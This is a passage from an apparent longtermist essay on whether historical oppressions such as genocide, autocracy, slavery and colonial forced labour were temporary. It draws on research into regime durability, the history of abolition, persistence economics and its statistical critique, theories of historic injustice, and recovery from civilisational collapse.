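This reply is right about what the word means, but it does not show that any particular genocide was recoverable for humanity. Humanity's prospects depend partly on which peoples are around to shape them, so if some are gone, it is an open question whether those prospects are as good as before. Anyone who assumes they are must think the surviving cultures can contribute roughly what the destroyed ones would have.

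Greaves's threshold for an existential catastrophe, a loss of 50% or 90% of the future's expected value, gives a rough way to test this. Suppose that the destruction of one people removes 0.1% of whatever value the future still holds. One genocide then comes nowhere near either threshold. But after 2,000 such losses the fraction remaining is

0.999<sup>2000</sup> ≈ 0.135

so more than 86% of the value has gone. If each loss removes only 0.01%, about 82% remains, and even the whole series falls well short of an existential catastrophe.

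Both percentages are invented, and nobody knows the right figure. It could easily be far smaller, since cultures overlap and a surviving people may hold much of what a destroyed one knew. LaDuke's figure of 2,000 also depends on what one counts as a nation. Still, the calculation shows that it matters whether one assesses the killings singly or together. Bostrom and Greaves define catastrophes as events, but European colonisation of the Americas was hundreds of separate wars, epidemics and expulsions over four centuries. Someone who assesses each of them separately could classify every one as local and never notice their combined effect.

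The destruction of a culture may matter more if other people could not independently arrive at what its members knew or made. People can often rediscover knowledge about nature. If every healer who knew how to use a certain plant dies, a later chemist can still discover the plant's chemistry, provided the plant survives. But LaDuke writes that the loss of cultural diversity and the loss of biodiversity are directly related, and if she is right, the plant may often disappear along with the healers. By contrast, no amount of research on the natural world would lead anyone to a lost language or body of stories.

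Values are somewhere in between. In the urn from the previous section, a colour with no balls left can never come back. If one ball in a hundred is red, removing it cuts red's expected long-run share from 1% to zero. But people can reinvent a value that nobody holds any more. Jains in India refused to kill or eat animals long before the Cathars existed, and Quakers in England refused to fight or swear oaths long after the Cathars were gone. So humanity probably lost much less of its moral range in Languedoc than the Cathars did. It is also hard to imagine the whole world adopting a religion whose holiest members thought it wrong to have children.

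The Quakers are a harder case for the longtermist reply. In the 1660s the English government imprisoned thousands of members of this small, unpopular sect. Nine of the twelve men who founded the London committee against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers. If Charles II had wiped out the sect as thoroughly as the inquisitors wiped out the Cathars, an observer using Bostrom's grid would have called it a local catastrophe, terminal only for the Quakers. Historians disagree about how much abolition owed to them. If it owed them a great deal, their destruction could have prolonged slavery for millions of people outside the sect, which nobody in the 1660s could have known.

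## Why past systems of oppression came to an end

Nearly every tyranny in history has fallen, and no country now recognises a legal right to own another person. Whether these oppressions were likely to end or the world got lucky depends on why they ended. For slavery, one question is whether it would have ended without the Quakers.

### Four sources of instability

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, writing for Forethought, name four things that have destabilised governments in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technology or social organisation, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete or the four never overlap.

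Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. German officers tried and failed to kill him in July 1944, and he stayed in power until the Allies had overrun most of the country. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded, and the peoples who had helped the Spanish were soon ruled by another empire. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

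New technology can change which values spread and which groups gain power. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. But such changes don't reliably favour freedom. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think farming, which led people to live close together in larger groups, probably made them more accepting of hierarchy.

Some rebellions succeed because the soldiers and police a government depends on join in or stand aside, while others could succeed even if those forces stayed loyal. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) point out in *After Putin* that mass protests often need help from insiders. Security forces usually decide the outcome, by refusing to protect the leader or by removing him.

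The Soviet Union and China both changed a great deal after Stalin and Mao died. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors ordered the release of about a million prisoners, and three years later Khrushchev denounced him to a closed session of the party congress. Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, his successors had arrested four leading radicals, including his widow. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. But the Soviet Communist Party held power for 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese Communist Party is still in power.

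### How long autocracies last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by its basic rules, written or unwritten, about which group leaders come from and whose interests count. By this definition, Egypt's regime survived the assassination of President Sadat because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. The Shah's regime in Iran ended in 1979, even though the clerics who replaced him were also autocrats.

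The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes and personalist ones, in which a single ruler controls policy and appointments, lasted a median of eight years. Military regimes had roughly a 13% chance of ending in any given year, and monarchies about 2%. If those rates stayed constant, a military regime would have about a 25% chance of surviving another ten years and a monarchy about an 82% chance.

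The end of a regime often doesn't free its subjects. More than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down were followed by another autocracy, so by one common measure the median unbroken stretch of autocracy was 28 years, twice as long as the median regime. Geddes and colleagues also found that fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. They warn that this comparison doesn't control for other differences between countries. Rulers may be more willing to negotiate where democracy already has good prospects.

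*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016, including democracies. Coups and changes guided by the people already in power were the most common endings, and the natural death of a leader seems to have been the rarest. Djuve and colleagues count smaller changes of rules as the end of a regime than Geddes and colleagues do. Where the two datasets overlap, Djuve and colleagues find 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy. The length of a typical regime therefore depends heavily on what counts as its end.

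Regimes also tend to fall in waves. About 20% broke down in 1848, when revolution spread across Europe, and almost as many did in the years right after each world war. Between 1880 and the First World War, only 1% to 5% fell in a typical year. Djuve and colleagues found that coups were especially frequent in the 1960s and 1970s. Those two decades make up almost a third of the period Geddes and colleagues studied, so the 14-year median may reflect the Cold War as much as autocracy in general.

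### Would an ageless Stalin still be in power?

Caplan said that if Stalin had managed to stop ageing, there was an 80% chance he would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He had used databases of political leaders to estimate how age changes their chance of losing power. He calculated that authoritarian leaders who never aged would stay in power only four years longer on average, on top of about 12.

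Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies a leader's risk of losing power, without assuming how that risk changes over time in office. He found that new dictators are in the most danger because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of their rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. He said few dictators die at home in bed and most fall to the frightening people around them. This was an informal account of a small model, and in 2023 Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still described the published results as forthcoming.

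Caplan's estimate that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80% chance of staying in power from 1953 to 2018 implies a risk of losing power of about 0.34% a year. Monarchs, the safest autocrats in Geddes and colleagues' comparison, lose power at about 5% a year, even excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions. At that rate, an ageless ruler would have less than a 4% chance of lasting 65 years. Caplan's estimate puts Stalin's yearly risk at about a fifteenth of the average monarch's, which seems too low, although Stalin had killed many of the people who might have replaced him.

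Sandberg's average also doesn't show how much the gain varies between dictators. If nine dictators out of ten gained nothing from agelessness and the tenth gained forty years, the average gain would still be four years. Whether a tyranny could become permanent depends on dictators like the tenth.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who held power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who ruled for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, which was the most common exit, while protests removed 24% and coups 10%. Death accounted for 40% of exits among personalist leaders who had ruled that long, and 50% among those who were also at least 65. So ageing matters much more for entrenched dictators than for dictators in general, most of whom don't last long enough for it to be a factor.

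Age can also bring down a ruler who is still alive. Mubarak wanted his son to succeed him, and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe seemed to be preparing the way for his wife. Both plans alienated powerful people, and both men lost power.

When a dictator dies in office, his regime usually survives. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor compared the 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012 with those who left in other ways.

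| | Leader died in office | Leader left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of exit | 6% | 32% |

Part of the difference is a selection effect. A ruler who dies in office has usually kept the support of the elite, who have good reason to agree quickly on a successor, whereas a coup or an uprising is a sign that the regime was already in trouble. Still, these figures make it hard to believe that a ruler's natural death is what usually frees people from autocracy.

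Caplan and Sandberg may both be right, because Caplan's claim about succession is mainly about ideology, while Sandberg's model is about time in office. Khrushchev emptied camps that Stalin might have kept full for decades, but this change would not appear in Geddes and colleagues' data as the end of a regime.

Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He considers medical progress as one possible explanation. If that is correct, death already removes dictators from power a little later than it used to.

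### Resistance by the enslaved

The four sources of instability explain how rulers lose power, but a practice that nearly all rulers accept can survive any number of changes of ruler. Slavery outlived thousands of governments, and the conquests that ended many empires mostly gave the conquerors more slaves.

Enslaved people resisted throughout this history. Spartacus and his followers fought the Roman army for two years before their defeat in 71 BC. Enslaved Africans and their allies in southern Iraq held out for fourteen years in the ninth century. Neither revolt ended slavery in its region.

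The revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in August 1791 ended slavery there. Nearly nine in ten people in the colony were enslaved. In 1793 French officials, who needed their help against Britain and Spain, declared them free, and in February 1794 the revolutionary government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies. Napoleon reversed this policy in 1802 and sent armies to the Caribbean. On Guadeloupe his troops forced people back into slavery, which lasted there until 1848. In Saint-Domingue the former slaves defeated the French, and in 1804 they declared the colony independent as Haiti.

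The same government had freed people in both colonies, so the different outcomes depended a lot on who won the fighting. Guadeloupe also shows that a country could reverse abolition even soon after proclaiming the rights of man.

Revolts put pressure on Britain too. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans, led by the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe, stopped work and rose up. The colonists killed or executed hundreds of them. Parliament passed its emancipation act in 1833, and many historians think the rising helped convince politicians that keeping slavery would lead to more bloodshed. In the American Civil War, roughly half a million enslaved people escaped to the Union side. Nearly 180,000 Black soldiers, many of them former slaves, served in the Union army.

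### Why Britain turned against slavery

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, quotes MacAskill's explanation of why he concentrates on British campaigners. MacAskill acknowledges that a full account of abolition would cover countless acts of resistance by enslaved people. But enslaved people had resisted in earlier societies too, so he wants to know why an abolition campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s and never before. Following the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, he finds slaves' resistance easy to understand but is surprised that people who benefited from slavery attacked it.

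In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that economic interests did more than humanitarian feeling to end the British slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. In his account, the British Caribbean's sugar economy declined after American independence, while British industrialists, who were growing richer and wanted free trade, came to resent sugar planters' special protection. If he was right, other industrial countries would probably have turned against slavery eventually, regardless of who campaigned there.

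Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the supposed decline hadn't happened by 1807. The Caribbean colonies still accounted for a large share of British trade, and planters had fertile new land to exploit in places such as Trinidad. Drescher thought Parliament had damaged a valuable part of Britain's economy, and he stressed popular politics rather than economic decline as the reason for abolition. In 1792 alone, about 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade.

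Most historians now think Drescher was right that the slave system was still valuable in 1807, though some point to a glut of sugar just before the vote. Williams's case is stronger for 1833, when many Jamaican planters were in difficulty. Even then, emancipation cost Parliament £20 million in compensation to slaveowners, about 40% of a year's government spending, while the slaves received nothing. The end of slavery in the United States is harder to explain by economic decline, because slave prices there were near their peak in 1860, just before the Civil War.

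In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown asks why people in Britain started to organise against slavery in the 1780s, when many had disliked it for decades without doing anything about it. His answer centres on the American Revolution. British writers mocked American slaveholders for demanding liberty, and Americans answered that Britain ran the slave trade. Slavery became an embarrassment in an argument about which side was morally superior. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade gave people a way to show that they and their empire still deserved respect, which is roughly what Brown means by "moral capital".

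The Quakers were ready for this moment because they had already argued out the question of slavery among themselves. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, had spent years publicly shaming fellow Quakers who held slaves, and they expelled him in 1738. Twenty years later the Quakers of Philadelphia began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 they barred members from owning any.

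Brown also suggests that if the thirteen colonies had stayed in the empire, the slaveholders of Virginia and South Carolina could have joined those of Jamaica in lobbying Parliament. Antislavery campaigners would then have had to threaten imperial unity to make any progress. He thinks the movement could easily have come much later or taken a very different form.

### Was abolition a matter of luck?

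MacAskill draws on Brown to argue that abolition was contingent. He thinks slavery could realistically have remained legal in a modern industrial world.

Schliesser accuses MacAskill of crediting moral change with ending slavery while hardly mentioning revolution, war and payments to slaveowners. He complains that MacAskill singles out the Quaker Benjamin Lay but never mentions Abraham Lincoln, or Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the Haitian Revolution. Schliesser also thinks MacAskill plays down antislavery thinkers who weren't Quakers, such as Adam Smith, and the many cultures that did without slavery.

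Schliesser has a good point that slave resistance helped cause abolition. MacAskill is right that resistance alone can't explain the timing, because slaves had always resisted, but a constant factor can still be necessary, as oxygen is for a fire. Without revolts, Parliament would have had less reason to fear the consequences of keeping slavery. Resistance also wasn't really constant, since no revolt before the Haitian Revolution had destroyed slavery across a whole colony and founded a state. None of this makes abolition inevitable, because Louverture could have lost, as the rebels in Guadeloupe did.

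Brown's evidence makes it easy to believe that British abolition could have come decades later. The argument that slavery might still be legal today is much weaker, because it also assumes that no other movement would have taken the place of the British one. Vermont's constitution of 1777 banned adult slavery, and Denmark announced in 1792 that it would end its slave trade, years before Britain did.

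These cases weren't independent, however. Campaigners in different countries read one another's work, and Britain later used its power to make other governments act against the slave trade. In 1850 British warships attacked slave ships in Brazilian ports, and Brazil soon passed a law that effectively ended its transatlantic slave trade. It abolished slavery itself in 1888. The dozens of countries that abolished slavery may therefore provide only a few separate pieces of evidence, and perhaps only one, about whether abolition was likely.

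Industrialisation doesn't seem to rule out forced labour either. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both brutally forced millions of people to work in the twentieth century. Those people were not legally property, and neither system lasted as long as Atlantic slavery, but the rulers clearly found forced labour compatible with factories.

### What "temporary" means after several thousand years

Slavery ended in some places long before the modern abolitionists, and sometimes it returned. The Chinese ruler Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves in AD 9 but lifted the ban three years later. In England, about a tenth of the people recorded in the Domesday survey of 1086 were slaves. Slavery died out there over the next century or so, though many of the rural poor remained serfs. About five hundred years later, English colonists in Barbados and Virginia built slave societies much harsher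 than medieval England's.

"Slavery was temporary" can mean that it has ended, that it was always going to end, or that it won't come back. History directly supports only the first. That claim is very weak on a longtermist's timescale, and would have been no comfort to anyone enslaved, because slavery could have lasted another ten thousand years and still counted as temporary. Ten thousand years is just 0.01% of the hundred million years that humanity might have left.

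Confucianism's official standing in China also lasted a very long time before it ended. In 136 BC Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty reserved official academic posts for experts in the Confucian classics. The imperial court abolished the examinations based on those classics in 1905, some 2,040 years later. Chinese reformers in the 1910s blamed Confucianism for the subjection of women and the young, although it wasn't a system of oppression in the same sense as slavery.

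Confucianism's influence varied a great deal. Buddhism and Daoism were sometimes more powerful at court, and the examinations became the main route to high office only after many centuries. Confucian doctrine changed too, and from the fourteenth century candidates had to follow the interpretations of Zhu Xi, who had died in 1200. But the classics kept their place through a succession of dynasties, none of which lasted much more than four centuries.

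The examinations helped keep the system going by rewarding the people who upheld it, much as typists trained on QWERTY kept that layout in use. A family that wanted a son in government paid for years of study in the classics. The sons who passed became officials, ran later examinations and had little reason to make their own learning worthless. Even the Mongols and the Manchus, who conquered China from outside, ended up using Confucian officials to govern it. In the 1850s Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed the examinations, led the Taiping rebellion, which attacked Confucian teaching. The rebellion failed, and at least twenty million people died in it.

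The system ended under a kind of foreign pressure that earlier dynasties had not faced. Industrial powers defeated China repeatedly, and after it lost a war to Japan in 1895, reformers argued that the country needed officials who understood science, engineering and modern government. Because this pressure had not yet appeared in 1800, an observer then would have been wrong to conclude that nothing was likely to end the system, even though it had lasted nearly two thousand years, through rebellions and two complete foreign conquests.

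People could make the opposite mistake about tyranny by expecting it to keep ending after a cause of past endings has disappeared. Although Djuve and colleagues write that "all political regimes eventually die", which sounds like common sense after the last two centuries, they also found that the rate of breakdown rises and falls from one period to another. Geddes and colleagues found that it differs more than sixfold between monarchies and military regimes. The rate depends on what threatens a regime and how well it is protected, so past endings support a forecast only while their causes persist. Every government studied so far has had mortal leaders and relied on people to carry out its orders, and none has ruled the whole world. Nobody can infer from their failure rates how long a government would last if all of that changed, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could.

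## How long past injustice continues to matter

Slavery had ended in Haiti by 1804, when the former slaves had defeated Napoleon's army, and it never legally returned. But in 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs for the former colonists, whose claimed losses included the people they had owned. Haiti borrowed from French banks to start paying, and it did not clear the resulting debts until the middle of the twentieth century, well over a century after slavery had ended.

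Economists have tried to measure the after-effects of oppression across regions. If a system can keep doing harm for centuries after its abolition, then the word "temporary" applies only to the institution.

### Slave exports and African incomes

Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, asked whether the African countries that lost the most people to slave traders are poorer today. Between 1400 and 1900, traders shipped about 12 million people across the Atlantic and took another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Shipping records give the port of departure but not the place of capture, so Nunn combined them with documents that recorded slaves' ethnicity, such as bills of sale and runaway notices. If 100,000 people left from a coastal country, and the documents listed four people from that country for every one from the landlocked country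 behind it, Nunn would count 80,000 as coming from the coastal country and 20,000 from the landlocked one.

Nunn compared the number of people taken as slaves per square kilometre from each of 52 countries with income per head in 2000. The countries that lost more people were poorer, even after he allowed for differences in climate, geography, natural resources and colonial ruler. If the relationship is causal, an average country with slave exports one standard deviation lower would have had an income per head of $1,864 instead of $1,249, or about 50% more. Nunn offers this figure only as an illustration. One standard deviation is also a very large step, roughly a fifty-fold difference in the number of people taken per square kilometre, because he measures exports on a logarithmic scale.

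Nunn found that the parts of Africa with the densest populations in 1400, which he takes to have been the most prosperous, tended to lose the most people to the slave trade. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the poorest societies sold the most slaves and simply stayed poor. Portuguese sailors looking for trading partners in West-Central Africa found none until they reached the kingdom of Kongo, which had a central government and a national currency. In 1526 its king, Affonso, wrote to Portugal that kidnappers were taking even nobles and members of his own family.

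Nunn also used each country's distance from the main slave markets to isolate variation in slave exports that was unrelated to how developed the country already was. He argues that planters chose the Caribbean for its climate, not for its closeness to particular African countries. This method gave estimates roughly two to four times as large but much less precise, and in one version the confidence interval had no limits.

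Nunn suggests that slave raiding turned neighbouring villages against each other and broke up states. The countries that lost more people had weaker states in the nineteenth century and are more ethnically divided today, although he calls this part of his analysis preliminary. The income gap between these countries and those that lost fewer people also widened after independence, perhaps because weak states mattered more once the colonial governments had gone. If so, some of the damage became visible only a century after the Atlantic trade ended, so it did not fade steadily.

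### Mistrust, forced labour and pogroms

The slave trades may have changed how much people trust one another as well as how much they earn. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, matched surveys of individual Africans with estimates of how many slaves traders had taken from each ethnic group. They found that people whose ancestors were heavily raided are less trusting today. To separate the influence of ancestry from that of place, they looked at people who live outside their ancestors' homeland. If mistrust came mainly from bad local courts and police, moving away should remove most of it. They concluded that most of the effect comes from people's own norms, beliefs and values.

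The effect may be much stronger in some regions than in others. Berggreen-Clausen and Gokmen re-examined the relationship and found it mostly in areas that suit the tsetse fly, which spreads sleeping sickness to people and livestock.

The mita was a system of forced labour that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. Communities inside its boundary had to send a seventh of their working-age men to the mines each year, while communities outside did not. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) compared districts on either side of the boundary because places close to it were probably similar before 1573. She estimates that the mita lowers household consumption in the affected districts today by about 25% and raises the share of children with stunted growth by about six percentage points.

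Dell traces these effects through land ownership and public services. Mita districts historically had fewer large landowners and less education, and today they have poorer road connections and more subsistence farming. She argues that the lack of large landowners hurt these districts because estate owners elsewhere used their influence to get roads built. Spanish officials had kept large estates out of the mita districts to protect the mines' supply of labour. Estate owners exploited their workers too, so her 25% estimate compares the mita with another harsh colonial system, and the harm compared with a free society could be larger.

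Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, studied a much longer period. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed the Jews and massacred them, while Jews in other towns escaped. Voigtländer and Voth treat these massacres as a sign of how antisemitic each town was. Towns where massacres took place saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party. They also had higher deportation rates after 1933, more attacks on synagogues in 1938 and more letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The link is surprising because many German towns had expelled their Jews in the later Middle Ages and had none for centuries.

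The pattern was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. This makes it hard to explain by fixed features of a town, such as its soil, and suggests that contact with outsiders can weaken even very old hatreds.

### Why neighbouring places can mislead

The economist Morgan Kelly thinks many results of this kind could be coincidences, because neighbouring places resemble one another. If one district is poor, the next one usually is too, and if slave raiders reached one village, they probably reached the villages around it. So when a region that suffered in the past happens to be poor today, a researcher with data on fifty towns there may seem to have fifty confirmations of a link, when they may amount to little more than one.

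*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) shows how much this matters with 250 imaginary towns scattered over a square map. Conley and Kelly gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value, generated independently so that neither could have caused the other. Within each set, nearby towns had similar values. They then tested for a relationship in the usual way, by dividing the estimated effect by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) to get a t-statistic. Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 as significant, because chance alone should produce one that far from zero only about 5% of the time.

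In these simulations, chance produced one 38% of the time. The t-statistic was beyond 3 in 21% of cases and beyond 4 in 8%. In one example it was −3.8. By the usual formula, a result at least that extreme should occur about once in 10,000 tries, but it occurred in one simulation in ten. The clustering made the variance of an average about 20 times larger than it would be for unrelated towns, so for estimating an average, the 250 towns gave about as much information as 12 independent ones.

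Broad geographic trends make the problem worse. Northern and southern Italy differ in so many ways that almost any historical variable with a north–south pattern will correlate with modern incomes, whether or not it affected them.

In the first version of his critique, Kelly (2019) replaced the main historical variable in each of 27 published studies with artificial noise that had a similar geographical pattern. The noise often fitted the modern data better than the real historical variable did. In *Understanding Persistence*, he accounted for broad trends in 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. He and Conley later extended the work to 30 studies and published the final version in 2025.

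Conley and Kelly's correction first fits a smooth surface over the map to absorb broad regional patterns. It then divides the places into a few large regions, usually four, and estimates the uncertainty from how much the regions differ, because large regions are closer to being independent than neighbouring towns are. With only four regions, a t-statistic has to exceed about 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level.

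The table gives their p-values for one leading result from each of the four studies. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship.

| Study and outcome | Observations | p-value, original method | p-value, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn: income | 52 | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Nunn and Wantchekon: trust in neighbours | 17,644 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Dell: household consumption | 1,477 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
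| Voigtländer and Voth: Nazi vote share | 320 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

None of the four results is significant at the 5% level after the correction. Conley and Kelly consider it reasonable to skip the second step for Nunn's result because the first step removes the clustering. Skipping it lowers his p-value to 0.09.

Only two of the 30 studies had results that remained significant at the 5% level. One linked folk tales in which tricksters get punished to higher trust today. The other found that the Spanish Inquisition left lasting economic damage where it was most active, which seems to be another case of persecution whose effects outlasted the institution responsible. But the Inquisition result did not hold up when Conley and Kelly tried a more cautious method that estimates the effect separately in each large region.

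### Does the evidence still count?

Conley and Kelly stress that a statistically insignificant result does not mean there was no effect. They think the legacies of history could be overwhelming or trivial, and that the available data are not enough to tell which. They also warn that other regressions in the same papers may be more robust than the ones they tested.

Conley and Kelly re-tested Dell's result for household consumption but not her stronger evidence, which is on height. Dell acknowledges that her household survey has little statistical power for the more flexible models, and she puts more trust in a national census of schoolchildren's heights. When Conley and Kelly re-tested Nunn and Wantchekon's finding, they added controls for parts of West Africa, so the result may not have collapsed solely because neighbours resemble each other.

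Nunn and Wantchekon can also use evidence from people who moved. Two people who now live in the same town share its roads, courts and climate, so if their trust differs according to their ancestry, similarities between neighbouring places are a less obvious explanation. Those similarities could still play a part, because their ancestors' homelands also bordered others with similar histories.

The corrected figures may also be wrong for a more general reason. Slave raiding devastated whole regions at once, so some of its real effect probably follows a smooth regional pattern, which the first step of the correction removes. Removing the pattern therefore risks discarding part of the effect, but researchers who leave it in risk counting coincidences as effects. Fifty-two countries provide too little data to avoid both risks.

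The removal of 18 million people almost certainly had lasting effects on Africa, and historians have described in detail how raiding broke up particular kingdoms. The dispute is mainly about how large those effects are, and nobody can confidently say whether the lasting cost to the worst-hit countries is half of their income or a twentieth of it.

### Waldron's waterhole

Even an exact measurement would not settle what anyone owes for the past. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that circumstances can change so that a situation that began as an injustice becomes what justice requires. He calls this the supersession thesis. He first developed it for the European settlement of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* he considers whether it also applies to the Palestinian right of return and to Israeli settlements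 in the Occupied Territories.

In his best-known illustration, several groups live in a dry country, each with its own waterhole and enough water. One group forces its way into another's waterhole and starts drinking there, which is unjust because it has water at home. Later, a drought dries up every waterhole except this one. The intruders would die without it, so they now have a right to share it, and expelling them to restore the original arrangement would be wrong. They have this right because their need changed, and they would have it even if they had stayed at home until the drought.

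In *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, Harrison (2021) describes how Waldron applies this to land that settlers wrongfully took from Maori in New Zealand. Millions of people who had no part in the theft now live there and need homes. A fair division of the country's resources among everyone there today might be quite different from how Maori held the land before the settlers came.

Waldron argues that changed circumstances, not age alone, can supersede an injustice. A thief who has kept a painting for a century cannot cite a change like the drought to justify keeping it. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that an unjust distribution of property can become just in certain limited circumstances. Patton doubts that colonisation in Australia clearly meets the conditions. Settlers there were not taking the land to avoid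 dying of thirst, and a country can make room for a large population without keeping everything its founders seized.

Harrison objects on different grounds, distinguishing restitution, which returns what somebody took, from reparation, which makes amends for taking it. He accepts that changed circumstances may end a claim to restitution but thinks a claim to reparation remains. On this view, the intruders in Waldron's example may keep drinking during the drought but still owe the owners something for the years when they took water by force. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) also defends redress against Waldron's thesis.

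If Harrison is right, a claim does not depend on the persistence studies. Suppose the descendants of enslaved people in some country are now as rich, healthy and trusting as their neighbours. Their ancestors' unpaid labour would still have been theft, and someone might still owe the descendants for it even though it no longer makes them poorer.

### Injustice that continues in a new form

History contains far more injustices than anyone could repair, so the political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev, in *Enduring Injustice* (2012), proposes concentrating on those that have roots in the past and still continue. Louis XIV's persecution of French Protestants in the 1680s was a grave wrong, but their descendants in London or Berlin suffer no injustice because of it now. Many Indigenous peoples, however, still suffer from what colonial governments did to them. Spinner-Halev can say that Waldron's thesis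 does not yet apply to these cases, because the injustice is still going on.

Waldron could accept this and reply that present injustice calls for a remedy whatever caused it, so the history adds nothing. On this view, a poor Lakota family should get help because it is poor. Spinner-Halev thinks this misses part of what is wrong, because some peoples have lost land they regard as sacred, and ordinary social policy treats their problem as a lack of income. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877 in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, but the Sioux refused it because they wanted the land back. The money has since grown to well over a billion dollars, and no one could explain why a poor community would leave it untouched without knowing the history.

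In *Injustice and the Reproduction of History* (2019), the political theorist Alasia Nuti argues that people can reproduce an injustice in new forms after it seems to have ended. Much of her book is about women, but the American South after the Civil War is perhaps the clearest example. The constitutional amendment that abolished slavery in 1865 made an exception for the punishment of crime. Within months, Mississippi required Black workers to carry written proof of employment, and its officials could arrest those without work as vagrants. Southern states then rented convicts, most of them Black, to plantations, railways and mines, and Alabama continued to do so until 1928.

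A study that compares the number of slaves in a place in 1860 with incomes there today treats slavery as a single harm whose effects lasted for generations. If Nuti is right, researchers should look for the decisions many later people made that kept the inequality going. The date an institution ended is then a poor guide to when the oppression ended. For example, anyone who records American slavery as finished in 1865 has to decide whether a man whom the state leased to a coal mine in 1900 was living under a new injustice or a continuation of the old one.

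Her account also gives a reason to doubt that such injustices are permanent. An inequality that people have to keep reproducing lasts only as long as they do so, and later generations can stop without undoing anything in the past. A government can still remedy poverty in the old mita districts, for example by building roads, even though it can't repair the dead miners' losses.

The longest effect in these studies lasted about 600 years, and it was weaker in the German cities that traded most. Calling an oppression "temporary" is misleading when its effects may last twenty generations. But 600 years is still far from permanent, and economists have no data that could show whether any of these effects will last even a hundred thousand years.

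## Whether humanity could recover from collapse or extinction

A collapse of world civilisation could last far longer than the six centuries over which economists have traced the effects of old injustices, but that wouldn't make it permanent. Bostrom says one might expect people to rebuild eventually, even after a global nuclear war. Anyone who calls a collapse permanent therefore has to explain why recovery would fail. Bostrom suggests some possible reasons: people might have destroyed a resource they needed, the human gene pool might have degenerated irreversibly, or someone might have discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation, and nobody could erase that knowledge.

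"Collapse" can mean quite different things. According to Roman's *Theories and Models*, Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established complexity. The fall of the western Roman Empire fits this definition well. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied recovery, uses the word much more narrowly to mean that nearly all the world's systems for food, water, power, transport, communication and government fail together for more than six months, which has never happened. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, so much of the evidence below comes from one person's estimates.

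The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans. The population took about two centuries to recover, but Europe's economy and technology did not collapse. Some historians think the plague helped bring about the industrial revolution, because survivors were richer and could demand higher wages, which gave employers a reason to invest in machines. Rodriguez notes that this theory is controversial. The economist Gregory Clark found that the gains disappeared within a century, and the economist Carl Frey points out that other European countries also had the plague but did not industrialise when Britain did.

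The city of Rome took much longer to recover. It had about a million people at its ancient peak and did not pass that number again until the 1930s. But most of the world was unaffected by Rome's fall, and scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad kept books that western Europeans had lost. Survivors of a global collapse would have no unaffected region to preserve knowledge for them.

### Would enough people survive?

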